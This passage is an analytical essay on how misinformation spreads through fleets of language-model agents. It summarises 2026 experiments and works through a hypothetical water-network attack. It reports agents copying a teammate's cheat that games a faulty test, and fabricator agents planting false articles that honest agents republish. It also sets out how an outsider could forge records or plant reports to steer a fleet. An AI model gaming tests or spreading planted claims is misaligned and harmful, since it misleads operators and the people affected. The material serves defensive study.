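Vaid then varied what the record contained. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only one cheat in 172, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated.

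Vaid's results suggest that two explanations are each partly right. The label may have acted as permission, and many agents cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. In a related test, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after merely reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The record also supplied a method, because every correct solution failed the faulty test and the cheat was an example of code that passed. This would explain why so many agents copied cheats labelled as rejected in the record.

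If the agents took the label as permission, they held a false belief about what was allowed, much as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the Anthropic incidents. But the rule was in their own instructions, so the mistake was negligent at best, and agents that only copied the method didn't have the excuse of a false belief. The study gives stronger evidence that a single record entry can change the behavior of nearly every agent that reads it, and weaker evidence that compliant agents are easy to steer. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

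Honest warnings helped if they came early. After a team chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record had already accepted it. In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The channel also mattered. An honest agent's note in the record, placed above its own code, made almost no difference.

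Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were planted to stay honest. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating when the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on which none of 3,055 agents cheated.

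The water network could produce similar labels by accident. If its control software marked every correctly formatted command as "accepted", an acting agent that saw this label on another pump's command to switch to A might think the decision had been approved.

### Questions with a right answer

An obvious objection to the tipping experiments is that they didn't test whether agents would adopt a false belief. A preference for cats over dogs can't be mistaken. In a naming game, the majority's word is the right answer because the aim is to match the next partner. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the game with live agents on networks of 16 and found that agents mostly chose the word they expected their partner to say. An agent that switches because its neighbours have switched is therefore responding correctly to the facts. A few of De Marzo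 and colleagues' opinion pairs involve factual claims, such as "climate change believer" and "climate change skeptic", but the prompt asked which opinion the agent wanted to support, not which was true.

Models conform on questions of fact, though the rates vary widely. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had seven peers all give the same wrong answer to problems with one right answer. Twelve open models adopted it in 13.3% of cases on average, and in 6.7% when told to reason step by step. De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its minimum wherever a model offered it, so they probably found more conformity than a fleet of reasoning agents would show. They also hid each agent's own earlier view, which may have inflated their results. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's earlier view, it gave in on 89% of questions, up from 8%.

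A group can also reach a wrong answer through discussion without anyone steering it. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that split four to three on a true-or-false question about whether spiders approach people, all with confidence of 0.63 or less. After three rounds of discussion, they agreed on the wrong answer, and two of them reported confidence of 0.80 and 0.72. They received no new evidence but were repeatedly exposed to one plausible explanation.

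The best evidence against the idea that a committed minority can tip a group on factual claims comes from Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. He measured how eight small open models revised a stated credence after hearing a peer's, then simulated populations of 10,000 that followed the measured rules. Committed agents that always gave a claim a credence of 0.95 made up as much as a tenth of the population, but they moved its final average by at most 0.15. They did prevent agreement. For one model, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91% to 17%. The shape of the network explained almost none of the outcome. However, a tenth is less than the 16% that Passaro and colleagues typically needed when committed agents were at random positions, so a larger minority might have done more. Four of the eight models also drifted to high credence in false claims on every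 type of network.

None of these experiments gave agents a steady supply of new evidence like the one the testing agents provide in the water network. The formula from De Marzo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much that might help. In log-odds, an agent's tendency to pick the favoured opinion equals 2β(m + h). With β = 2, unanimous peers shift this by 4, about as much as an average round of all twenty pump reports shifts an acting agent's belief. The limiting bias of 0.27 shifts it by only 1.07, which is equivalent to five or six average reports. If agents weighed reports and peers on the same scale, a group with no bias of its own that was stuck on A would leave A once each member had read about six honest reports. It is unknown whether models weigh them this way. Selective sharing would also make leaving A harder, since it sets back an agent linked to three testing agents by 2.57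 a round.

### Whether the attacker needs a member

The other objection, that committed agents are dishonest members rather than an outside influence, matters less than it seems, because each committed agent in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments contributed only a name and an opinion on a list. Anyone who could edit the list could have added the same 35 lines. They also point out that agents respond to the majority they observe, whatever the real one is. In many of Vaid's experiments, too, the cheating teammate was only an entry he placed in the record.

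Models may adopt a repeated answer even when no names are attached to it. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six small open models a wrong answer repeated on six lines, with no indication of who had given it. The models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to check them. Labelling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the figure to 57.4%. Much of what looks like conformity in small models may therefore be a response to repeated text, which an outsider can supply without joining the group.

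An outsider would find it harder to replace Passaro and colleagues' committed agents, because those agents took part in meeting after meeting. Without an agent in the group, the outsider would need lasting control over something that many agents read, most obviously a shared record. Suppose the hundred acting agents behaved like De Marzo and colleagues' agents, with β = 2 and a bias of 0.2 towards B, and a forged list showed every pump running A. About 96 of them would switch to A. The outsider could then restore the true list, which would now show about 96 pumps on A, more than enough to keep them there.

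## How planted reports spread and outlast their source

A planted report appears to be evidence about setting B itself, whereas a forged list of pump settings shows an acting agent only what other agents have supposedly chosen. The outsider can also plant a report without waiting for the unlucky results that selective sharing depends on. An invented report of three successes in ten trials lowers an acting agent's log-odds by 0.80, which cancels four average honest reports. It wouldn't stand out, because about one honest report in ten is at least that bad.

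The damage from a planted report depends on whether agents argue about it, store it or repeat it to others. Three sets of experiments from 2026 cover these possibilities, each with a more powerful attacker than the last. In the first, some honest agents read a false passage. In the second, a witness lies to the group. In the third, an agent keeps publishing false articles on a web that the others search.

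### Whether discussion filters out a falsehood

Becker and colleagues had three copies of the same model debate a question after some had read a false passage about it. The copies discussed it for three turns and then voted, with up to two more turns to break a tie. The questions were commonsense puzzles, everyday moral judgments, and factual questions that take several steps to answer.

Debate appears to protect the group well. GPT-OSS-120B got 87% of the moral judgments right on its own, but only 18% after reading the false passage. When one of three debaters had read the passage, the group got 73% right.

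That comparison changes two things at once, though, because the debaters could talk to one another and two of them had never seen the passage. To separate the two effects, Becker and colleagues also ran a vote in which three copies answered separately and the majority answer won. The same number of copies had read the passage as in the debate. The table gives the share of moral judgments that GPT-OSS-120B got right.

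| Copies that had read the false passage | Matched vote, no discussion | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| One of three | 84.8% | 73.1% |
| Two of three | 38.6% | 52.6% |
| All three | 30.1% | 43.0% |

(The bottom row is well above 18% partly because the prompts differed. With the debate's instructions, a lone copy that had read the passage got 32% right.)

When one of the three copies was misinformed, the agents did 12 percentage points better by voting without discussion than by debating. The two copies without the false information outvoted the third, whereas debate gave the third a chance to persuade them. Without the vote for comparison, an experimenter would have wrongly concluded that debate helped the agents recover from the misinformation.

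Across three open models and three kinds of question, debate with one misinformed agent was never significantly better than the matched vote, and on moral judgments it was worse for every model. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per question, while the vote used at most 4,800.

Debate helped when most of the agents had read the passage, beating the matched vote by up to 24 points. One model, Llama 3.3, still did worse in debate than in the vote on the commonsense puzzles. But a debate among three misinformed agents scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read the passage.

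The bottom row of the table applies to a planted report in a shared record, because all hundred acting agents may read the report. If they all do, no agents are left to outvote the misinformed ones. Outvoting wouldn't protect the water network anyway, because a misinformed agent in the minority still switches its own pump to A. In debates among five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

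### How a wrong answer wins support

In Becker and colleagues' experiments, misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed with their peers more often. A misinformed agent differed from a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. The experiments showed no sign that misinformed agents were unusually persuasive. When an agent that hadn't read the passage disagreed with a peer, it was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if that peer was misinformed.

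Peers also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last in each turn (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). This makes it risky to let the last speaker decide for the group. When GPT-OSS-120B debated moral judgments under that rule with one misinformed copy, its accuracy was 65% instead of 73%.

In the same experiments, true passages apparently spread more easily than false ones on the commonsense puzzles, perhaps because the models could partly work out the right answer for themselves. Giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25% to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and one model showed none.

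### A one-sentence warning

The simplest defence Becker and colleagues tried was to warn every agent, in one added sentence, that extra information might be wrong and should be checked against the agent's own knowledge and the task. When all three agents were misinformed, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting. When one agent was misinformed, it helped only in some cases, by 6 to 10 points. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true or absent.

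A reviewing agent did worse. It read the debate and listed every claim that the question didn't support, but its list never raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. This may be because it spoke only after the other agents had settled on their answers.

To follow the warning, agents must compare what they read with what they know. They can do this for a moral judgment or a puzzle about everyday objects. But an acting agent has no independent knowledge of whether setting B holds pressure, so it would have nothing to compare a planted report with. The same lack of knowledge may explain why Usman's warning about a biased ranking had almost no effect, since a model can't recall the posts that the ranking left out.

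The harm in these debates is probably close to a worst case, because Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models had judged misleading. On the puzzles and the moral judgments, the passages they left out reduced a single agent's accuracy only a third to a seventh as much.

### One false witness among five

The agents in *When Truth Is Distributed* could not fall back on general knowledge. They had to work out where an object had ended up after several moves, and each of the five had seen only some of the moves. One of the 120 stories is about a turnip:

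1. The turnip starts in a green pantry.
2. Amelia moves it to a blue box.
3. Hannah moves it to a green bottle.
4. Lucas moves it back to the green pantry.

Hannah and Lucas both see the last move, but no agent sees all three. No agent can determine the answer from its own observations, but the four agents other than Hannah can by combining theirs.

The researchers ran every story twice, once with all five agents honest and once with a false witness. Here the false witness was Hannah, who knew where the turnip was but said it had since been moved back to the green bottle. Another agent, Mason, had truthfully reported last seeing it there, which gave the lie some support. The agents read one another's testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted privately, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows the answers that at least three of the four agents other than the false witness agreed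 on, over 360 runs of each version with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5.

| Final verdict | All honest | One false witness |
|---|---|---|
| True location | 261 (72.50%) | 51 (14.17%) |
| Location in the false testimony | 16 (4.44%) | 156 (43.33%) |
| "Unknown" or no majority | 81 (22.50%) | 152 (42.22%) |
| Some other location | 2 (0.56%) | 1 (0.28%) |

When the false witness was present, the group agreed on the false location in about half of the failures and reached no agreement in the other half. An attacker who wants to steer the group needs it to agree on the false location, but either failure is enough to disrupt it. DeepSeek-v4-pro's errors were concentrated on the false location, whereas Grok-4.5 more often answered "unknown".

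The fall from 72.50% to 14.17% overstates how gullible the agents were. They had been told that at most one participant might be unreliable, and that "unknown" was the right answer if the evidence fitted two locations. Once Hannah lies, the testimony fits exactly two, one if she is the unreliable witness and the other if Lucas is. An agent that saw neither the last move nor anything after it has good reason to answer "unknown". The clearest errors are the 156 runs in which the group agreed on the false location, still nearly ten times as many as without the lie.

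Disruption would do little harm in the water network, because divided agents would leave many pumps on B. But if a fleet's agents all had to agree before acting, for example to confirm a burst main before closing it, an outsider could do harm just by keeping them in doubt.

Hannah's invented move is an example of one of three kinds of lie in the experiment. In other stories, the false witness claimed to have watched for longer than it had, or presented a genuine old message as the latest news. For GPT-5.5, inventing a move did the most damage and re-dating an old message did the least. The re-dated message is close to selective sharing, since only its arrival time is false.

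### What remains when the false witness leaves

Most of the damage in these runs appeared with the first exchange of testimony. To test whether the false witness's later arguments mattered, the researchers reran the 120 stories with GPT-5.5 and removed that witness after its first testimony.

The other four reached the truth in 93 of the 120 runs when the departing witness left no relevant testimony, but in only 37 when it left false testimony. The four had the same observations in both cases, so one false statement caused the drop, not the loss of a witness. The results were similar in runs where the false witness stayed and argued.

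The honest agents kept the falsehood going themselves. In the last round, 273 of their statements still cited the departed witness's testimony, and 197 of those endorsed its false location. More than 90% of statements cited the honest witness to the last move, so the agents had not overlooked the truth. In the main experiment, the remaining three agents also cited both witnesses about equally often, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the false witness's location and 25.4% endorsed the honest one's.

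Becker and colleagues saw the reverse on the commonsense puzzles, where true information had the advantage. This is probably because a model can judge whether a puzzle's answer makes sense, but nothing about a turnip makes a pantry more plausible than a bottle. A pump report is more like the turnip example, since common sense gives a model little basis for judging whether the report is true.

The researchers also added three observers that had seen none of the moves. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they agreed on the true location about as often as the participants (32 runs against 31), but on the false location much less often (18 runs against 51). When the observers took part in the discussion, agreement on the false location fell by 90% across the whole group, and agreement on the true location also fell.

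Observers therefore prevented steering without restoring the true belief. An operator of the water network might be happy with that if undecided agents left their pumps as they were. The acting agents' rule doesn't cover a credence of exactly 0.5, so the operator would have to add that instruction.

### From accepting a claim to publishing it

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, gave each agent a private memory and the whole group a simulated web that any of them could search or publish to. An agent could therefore store a false claim where others could look it up later, which neither experiment described above allowed. The paper cites a real case from 2026 in which paid services published many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that doesn't exist, and several AI assistants then recommended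 it.

The typical group had five honest agents and one fabricator, an agent instructed to promote an invented claim. Before the first round, the fabricator published an article supporting the claim on a web that otherwise held only genuine pages on related topics. Each of the ten rounds then went as follows.

1. Each agent searches the web for the claim and sees the top three results.
2. It reads its neighbours' latest messages, then accepts the claim, rejects it or answers "uncertain", and sends a short message of its own.
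3. It rewrites its private memory to include what it has read and concluded.
4. The fabricator publishes another article, and so does every honest agent that accepted the claim.

The articles from step 4 can turn up in anyone's search in the next round, so an honest agent that accepts the claim produces what looks like a second source for it.

In one run, the claim was that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. An honest agent based on GPT-5.5 searched and found the fabricator's article along with two genuine pages about other Xiaomi wristbands. It answered "uncertain" and correctly explained that the only source mentioning the Rowan was the article making the claim. In the next round, after a neighbour sent a message accepting the claim, the agent accepted it too and published its own article about the product. Anyone who searched after that could find two articles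 by different agents, both originating from the same false claim.

This is double counting again, but harder to spot than in selective sharing. A duplicated pump report has the same numbers as the original, so an agent could recognise it. The second Rowan article had a different author and wording.

### How many claims the agents accepted

Yu and colleagues tested 540 invented claims on ten models. When simply asked about the claims, no model accepted more than 9.1% of them. After ten rounds with the fabricator, acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and the communication network. In most of these runs, the fabricator used the same model as the honest agents. In a further test on 100 of the claims, it always used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table shows six of the models, in groups where every agent could message every other.

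| Honest agents' model | Asked directly | Fabricator uses the same model | Fabricator uses Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |

The three strongest models accepted far fewer claims than the others, and fewer still when a weak model wrote the false articles. Claude Opus 5's acceptance rate fell from 47.2% to 10.0%. The test with the weak writer used a smaller sample of claims, but a difference that large suggests well-written falsehoods are much more effective. An attacker can use a strong model as easily as an operator can, though the strongest sometimes refuse to write false articles. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to write the first article for 13 of the 540 claims,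 Claude Opus 5 for three, and the other eight models for none.

Adding fabricators made little difference. With five honest Qwen3-8B agents, going from one fabricator to five raised acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%. One fabricator also convinced most of a group of nine honest agents. The number of false search results had a similarly small effect. When Yu and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B ten results once, with no interaction between agents, one false article among them produced 88.1% acceptance, and five or more produced at least 98.0%.

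Believing an ordinary product announcement was a reasonable mistake, although "uncertain" would have been a more careful answer. All the invented things were new to the web, so no page contradicted them, and companies do release wristbands that a model has no information about. But Yu and colleagues also included impossible claims, such as ones that broke a law of physics or a mathematical definition. The four Qwen models accepted 82.4% of these, compared with 97.8% of the most plausible claims. Believing the impossible claims was negligent, because the models could have rejected them without any search.

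The false beliefs also influenced later answers. For 260 of the claims, Yu and colleagues asked the models for three recommendations after the discussion, such as three members of a pop group to follow. GPT-5.5 included the invented name in 35.5% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 15.3%. Letting the models search again lowered these figures only to 30.1% and 13.1%.

### How much republishing adds

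In this experiment, republishing by honest agents hardly affected acceptance of the false claim. Acceptance among Qwen3-8B agents was 83.1% when Yu and colleagues stopped the honest agents from publishing anything, compared with 84.4% when they allowed it. The fabricator's own articles were enough, because it published a new one every round, every agent searched for the exact wording of the claim, and each search returned only three results.

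The loop could matter much more where the original report is hard to find, or where agents add up evidence instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, as in the water network. Suppose an outsider plants a single report there of three successes in ten, and ten acting agents each post a summary of it to the shared record. Another agent that mistakes the ten summaries for ten separate tests lowers its log-odds for B by about 8.0, so its credence in B falls from 0.98 to 0.02. The planted report alone would have lowered it to 0.96.

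Deleting the planted report would not undo this, because the ten summaries would stay in the record. The operator would have to find every entry derived from the report, and those entries might not list their sources.

### After the fabricator stops

Yu and colleagues tested persistence by withdrawing the fabricator before the fifth round, so that it sent no more messages and published no more articles. The honest agents continued as before. For two small models and all four levels of plausibility, acceptance at the end of the tenth round was within 0.8 percentage points of its level at the fifth. Leaving the fabricator active made a difference of at most 2.6 points.

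This is weaker evidence of stubborn belief than it appears. All the fabricator's articles stayed online, and the agents searched for the claim again in every round. An agent that kept finding the same false articles had little reason to change its mind. The experiment shows that silencing the author of a false report achieves almost nothing if the report stays up. It doesn't show whether the belief would fade or persist in the agents' memories if someone took the articles down. The false testimony about the turnip likewise stayed on the board after its author had left.

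The agents also had no source of fresh evidence about the claims. In the water network, honest testing agents produce about twenty more successes than failures in an average round. If the ten summaries had lowered an acting agent's credence to 0.02, reading all twenty reports each round would bring it back to 0.5 after one average round and to 0.98 after two. If it read only three reports a round, it would need about seven rounds to reach 0.5. This recovery assumes that nobody posts more summaries in the meantime and that the agent doesn't count the old ones again each time it consults the record.

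### Corrections

Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare four measures against this kind of persistence, and they removed the fabricator in every case. The reminder and the labels were in place from the start, and the other two measures began in the sixth round.

| Measure | Claims accepted, averaged over agents | Claims that all five agents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently and assess sources | 79.7% | 76.3% |
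| "Official source" label on the genuine pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One article refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim is false | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The labels had little chance of working because the genuine pages they marked as official never mentioned the invented product or person. An agent that trusted those pages completely would still have found nothing in them that contradicted the claim. Labels might help more where official pages contradict a false report.

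The refuting article did well given how many articles it competed with. By the time it appeared, the fabricator had published five articles and the honest agents up to 25 more, and a search returned only three results. The refutation also made a limited case. A different model wrote it and was told to explain why the false post failed to establish its claim, without treating missing evidence as proof of the opposite.

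The notice was more effective because it went straight to every honest agent and didn't depend on a search. It quoted the claim and said that a review had found it false. The agents still accepted 27.8% of the claims. Qwen3-8B is a small model and was among the more credulous of the ten models, so a stronger one might respond better.

Both of the effective measures require someone to know which claim is false. The operator of the water network would first have to spot the planted report, which is difficult when one honest report in ten looks just as bad. Attackers could also exploit the notices themselves. Agents that drop a belief whenever they receive an official notice against it would drop a true belief just as readily if an outsider could forge the notice. None of the four measures worked like ARGUS, a defence mentioned by Becker and colleagues that is designed to correct false statements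 as they pass between agents.

### Which results need a dishonest member

Becker and colleagues' debates had no dishonest member, so their results apply directly to a fleet that an outsider has misled. Much the same is true of the DelibTrace test. A falsehood may also start inside the fleet. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) models how one agent's made-up claims spread through a group of six, and reports that without defences they spread slightly faster than they died out.

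Yu and colleagues' fabricator was a dishonest member of the group, but an outsider able to publish on the same web would have been almost as effective. When the honest Qwen3-8B agents could search the web but had no messages or memory, they accepted 85.0% of the claims, about the same as when they had all three. Their only contact with the fabricator in that case was through the articles it published. When they could only exchange messages, they accepted 27.5%.

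The false witness is harder to replace. In the test where it left early, a single statement was enough, so the attacker didn't need a member that could stay and argue. But the statement was persuasive because it came from one of only two agents that had seen the last move. To have the same effect, an outsider would have to forge or alter a report from an agent that the others regard as a first-hand witness, which usually takes more access than posting a web page.

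Such a forgery would achieve less the more agents report on the same fact. Twenty testing agents all try setting B, so one forged report of three successes in ten cancels out only four average honest ones. If only one testing agent reported on some fact, such as whether a district's pressure sensor still works, no other report would contradict a forgery in that agent's name.

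## When a shared false belief becomes joint harmful action

A misled acting agent switches one pump back to A, which the city can easily tolerate. But suppose the network loses its protection once 60 of the hundred pumps are off B, and each acting agent has a 5% chance of wrongly preferring A. The danger then depends almost entirely on whether the agents make this mistake independently or together.

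### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that at least 60 of them are wrong at once is

P = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k), summed from k = 60 to k = 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick which k agents err. This comes to about 1.6 × 10^−51, which is zero for any practical purpose. If all hundred agents rely on one shared belief, and that belief is false with probability 0.05, the chance is 5%.

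On average, five agents are wrong in both cases. Sharing makes the errors happen at the same time without adding to them, which matters only because the harm has a threshold. If every wrong pump did the same small damage regardless of the others, the two fleets would do equal damage on average.

Most real fleets fall in between. In the table, the agents are divided into equal groups, and each group relies on its own source, which is false with probability 0.05.

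| Separate sources | Chance that at least 60 agents err |
|---|---|
| 100 (one per agent) | 1.6 × 10^−51 |
| 10 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 860 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

Even ten sources give up nearly all the protection that a hundred provided, though one in 360,000 may still be good enough.

Agents can also share a source without all believing it. Suppose a false report reaches every agent and each independently accepts it half the time. Sixty or more will accept it in 2.8% of cases, which lowers the overall risk from 5% to 0.14%. If each agent accepts it 70% of the time, the risk rises to 4.9%. A fleet of moderately sceptical agents would therefore be quite safe, provided their scepticism varied independently.

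Copies of one model probably don't vary that way. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, five agents running Qwen3-8B accepted 84.4% of the invented claims on average. If they had decided independently, all five would have accepted the same claim about 43% of the time, but they did so 81.5% of the time. They agreed partly because they read the same articles and one another's messages, and partly because some claims were easier to believe. Either way, an acceptance rate of 50% may mean that the whole fleet believes half of the false reports, which would make the risk 2.5%, not 0.14%.

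All these figures are for falsehoods that occur by accident, 5% of the time. An outsider chooses when to plant a report, so the relevant number is how often planting one works. Selective sharing can also pass the threshold. When every undecided acting agent reads three random reports plus the propagandist's selection, nearly 90 of the hundred prefer A after one round.

### From belief to joint action

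A shared false belief does harm only if the agents' rules lead them to act harmfully on it. The acting agents must run A whenever their credence in B is below 0.5, so once they hold the false belief, they have to switch off B. If their rule were to run B until the operator ordered otherwise, they would keep running B despite holding the same belief.

The agents must also act within the same window. Suppose each acting agent reads the shared record once a day, at times spread evenly across the day. A planted report would have to stay up for more than 14 hours for 60 agents to read it. If every agent read the record once a minute, the report would have to stay up for only a minute.

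The belief must also go uncorrected until the agents act. This depends on the previous condition, because the operator has longer to notice the first few pumps switching when agents act at different times. A fast fleet is harder to correct in time but may recover sooner, since its agents read the correction as quickly as the falsehood.

### A false tweet and five minutes of selling

The best-documented case of one false statement moving many traders at once occurred on April 23, 2013, when someone took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted, "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." KQED reported that the post went out at 1:07 p.m. Eastern time, while International Business Times reported 1:05.

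The Dow Jones index of thirty large American companies fell from 14,699 to 14,555, or about 1%. The larger S&P 500 index fell 0.93%. Since its companies were worth about $14.6 trillion, Reuters put the loss at $136.5 billion. That figure is arithmetically correct but easy to misread, because it describes a short-lived loss on paper. The Associated Press (2013) reported that the turmoil lasted about five minutes and that stocks, bonds and oil were back near their earlier prices by about 1:13. People who sold near the bottom took lasting losses, and whoever bought from them gained.

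The attacker had no control over any trader or trading program. Selling shares on news of an attack on the president breaks no rule, and enough traders sold within the same few minutes to move the whole market. The correction came too late to prevent the fall but soon enough to reverse it. So the case meets the conditions for joint action, although the damage was small and brief. (A 1% fall is also far too small to trigger the exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large drop.)

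Many of the sellers could have checked the report. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the false message never appeared on the agency's news wire, which media outlets around the world use as their source. A trader with access to the wire could have seen that it carried nothing about an explosion. By the standard that separates blameless error from negligence, a seller who skipped that check was probably negligent, unless waiting even a minute would have been very expensive.

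It is less clear how much of the selling was automatic. Two days later, Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, asked whether high-frequency trading programs that read the tweet had crashed the market. He recalled that within the previous year the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted that hackers would post a fake story on a major news site, bots would repeat it, and the market would crash. Gambini (2015), in *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*, quotes the media scholar Tero Karppi, who warned of "unpredictable consequences" when computers act on what spreads on Twitter faster than people can respond. But we can't tell from the fall alone who sold because of the tweet and who sold because prices were already dropping. The second group would have been reacting to something true, and would have passed the effect of the falsehood on to others who had never seen it.

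### Fake cars on a navigation app

A navigation app is closer to the water network because it is a shared record. It collects reports from vehicles, estimates the traffic on each road and sends many drivers the same advice. Franklin and colleagues cite Sinai and colleagues (2014) and Wang and colleagues (2018) on attacks in which fake vehicles, called "ghost riders", feed false traffic data to such an app. They say this can send drivers into a single chokepoint and cause gridlock on demand.

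They do not report how many drivers were diverted or measure any resulting jam. The case supports the claim that an outsider can change the advice many drivers receive, but it is weak evidence about how much harm follows. Drivers can ignore the advice, and many will not be using the app.

Traffic also corrects itself. As real cars crowd into the chokepoint, they slow down, and the app detects the delay and sends later drivers elsewhere. An attacker would have to keep supplying enough false data to hide the jam. The water network has no such feedback unless someone measures the pressure, because an acting agent that has switched to A learns nothing about B from its own pump.

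### When acting pays only if others act

The acting agents' decisions don't depend on what the other pumps are doing. In many joint tasks, though, an agent should take part only if enough others will, and an outsider can then exploit each agent's expectations about the others.

Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, studied this problem in politics. A regime falls only if enough citizens join an uprising. Nobody knows exactly how strong the regime is, and it can use propaganda to look stronger. Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, set out a general model that has Edmond's as a special case. In a simple version, the regime has strength θ and falls if the share of citizens who attack is greater than θ. Attacking costs each citizen t, and a successful uprising pays each attacker 1. Citizen i sees the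 signal

xᵢ = θ + m + noise

where m is the amount by which the regime exaggerates its strength. A citizen attacks if the signal is below a cutoff, x*.

In the first case, there is no propaganda (m = 0) and citizens know nothing about θ beyond their own signals. Three steps then give the point at which the regime just survives.

1. At the critical strength θ*, the share of citizens who attack is exactly θ*. This is the share whose noise puts their signal below x*.
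2. A citizen whose signal is exactly x* thinks the regime is weaker than θ* with probability 1 − θ*, because the noise is symmetric.
3. That citizen is indifferent between attacking and staying at home, so the probability of success must equal the cost, t.

Therefore 1 − θ* = t, so θ* = 1 − t. If the cost of attacking, t, is 0.4, regimes with strength below 0.6 fall. A regime of strength 0.7 would fall if more than 70% of citizens attacked, but it survives only because too few of them expect the others to attack.

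Propaganda works best when citizens' signals are precise, because citizens then see nearly the same thing and a small distortion moves most of them across the cutoff below which they attack. Suppose the cutoff is 0.1 above the regime's true strength and the noise in the signals has a standard deviation of 0.1. Without propaganda, 84% of citizens attack. If the regime exaggerates its strength by 0.2, only 16% do. With noise ten times as large, the same exaggeration lowers the share only from 54% to 46%.

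This calculation holds the cutoff fixed, as if citizens never suspected propaganda. Edmond's citizens know that the regime has a reason to exaggerate and allow for it, but they can't always undo the distortion. Kyriazis and Lou show that when each unit of exaggeration reduces the regime's payoff by the same amount, regimes across a range of strengths all send the same inflated report, so a citizen who recognises that report still can't tell which of those regimes sent it.

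Edmond finds that, for a fixed number of signals, making them precise enough makes the regime harder to overthrow. Adding signals makes it easier to overthrow if the regime's cost of manipulating them also rises, unless the regime has strong economies of scale in controlling information. A shared record offers close to an extreme economy of scale, because one altered entry reaches every agent. An operator would gain little by adding reports to the same record if the outsider could alter them all as easily as one.

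Manipulation can also be wasted effort. Kyriazis and Lou call it effective only if it saves regimes that would otherwise have fallen. In their model, this happens when the cost of attacking is intermediate. If the cost is low, regimes may still exaggerate but the same ones fall, and if it is high, they don't exaggerate. These limits apply only if even the smallest exaggeration has a real marginal cost; otherwise, manipulation is always effective. Making the first false report harder to plant could therefore matter more to a fleet's operator than making the hundredth harder.

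Like the regime, the outsider in the water network is trying to prevent joint action, although it seems to want to cause it. The network stays protected as long as at least 41 pumps run B, so protection is a joint action. The outsider may only have to keep enough agents in doubt, as with a burst main that agents must agree on before closing it.

The citizens' reasoning doesn't carry over. They work out how the regime would behave at every level of strength and how everyone else would respond, which is a lot to expect of an agent reading a log. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) instead assumes that citizens take their signals at face value, and it adds an opposition leader who sends counterpropaganda. Taking signals at face value is probably closer to how language models treat selected reports, given how little Usman's warning about a biased ranking changed their recommendations.

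### Language models in a threshold game

*Be Careful Who You Trust*, published in September 2026, tested language models in a stag hunt, a game with a similar structure. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. An agent that chooses stag earns 4 points if enough others do too and nothing if they don't, while one that chooses hare always earns 2.

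In the main setting, at least three of the five agents had to choose stag for that choice to earn 4 points, while the safe choice always earned 2. An agent should choose stag if it expects each of the others to do so with a probability of at least about 0.39. At that probability, it has an even chance that two or more of the other four will join it, so its expected score is 2 points, the same as for the safe choice. The agents announced their choices in a fixed order, each with a one-sentence justification, and could read all earlier announcements. All five ran on the same model, and the researchers tested seven models.

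The program inverted the choices of some agents, both in the record and in the action it carried out. Groups succeeded 97.2% of the time with one agent inverted and 12.3% of the time with four inverted.

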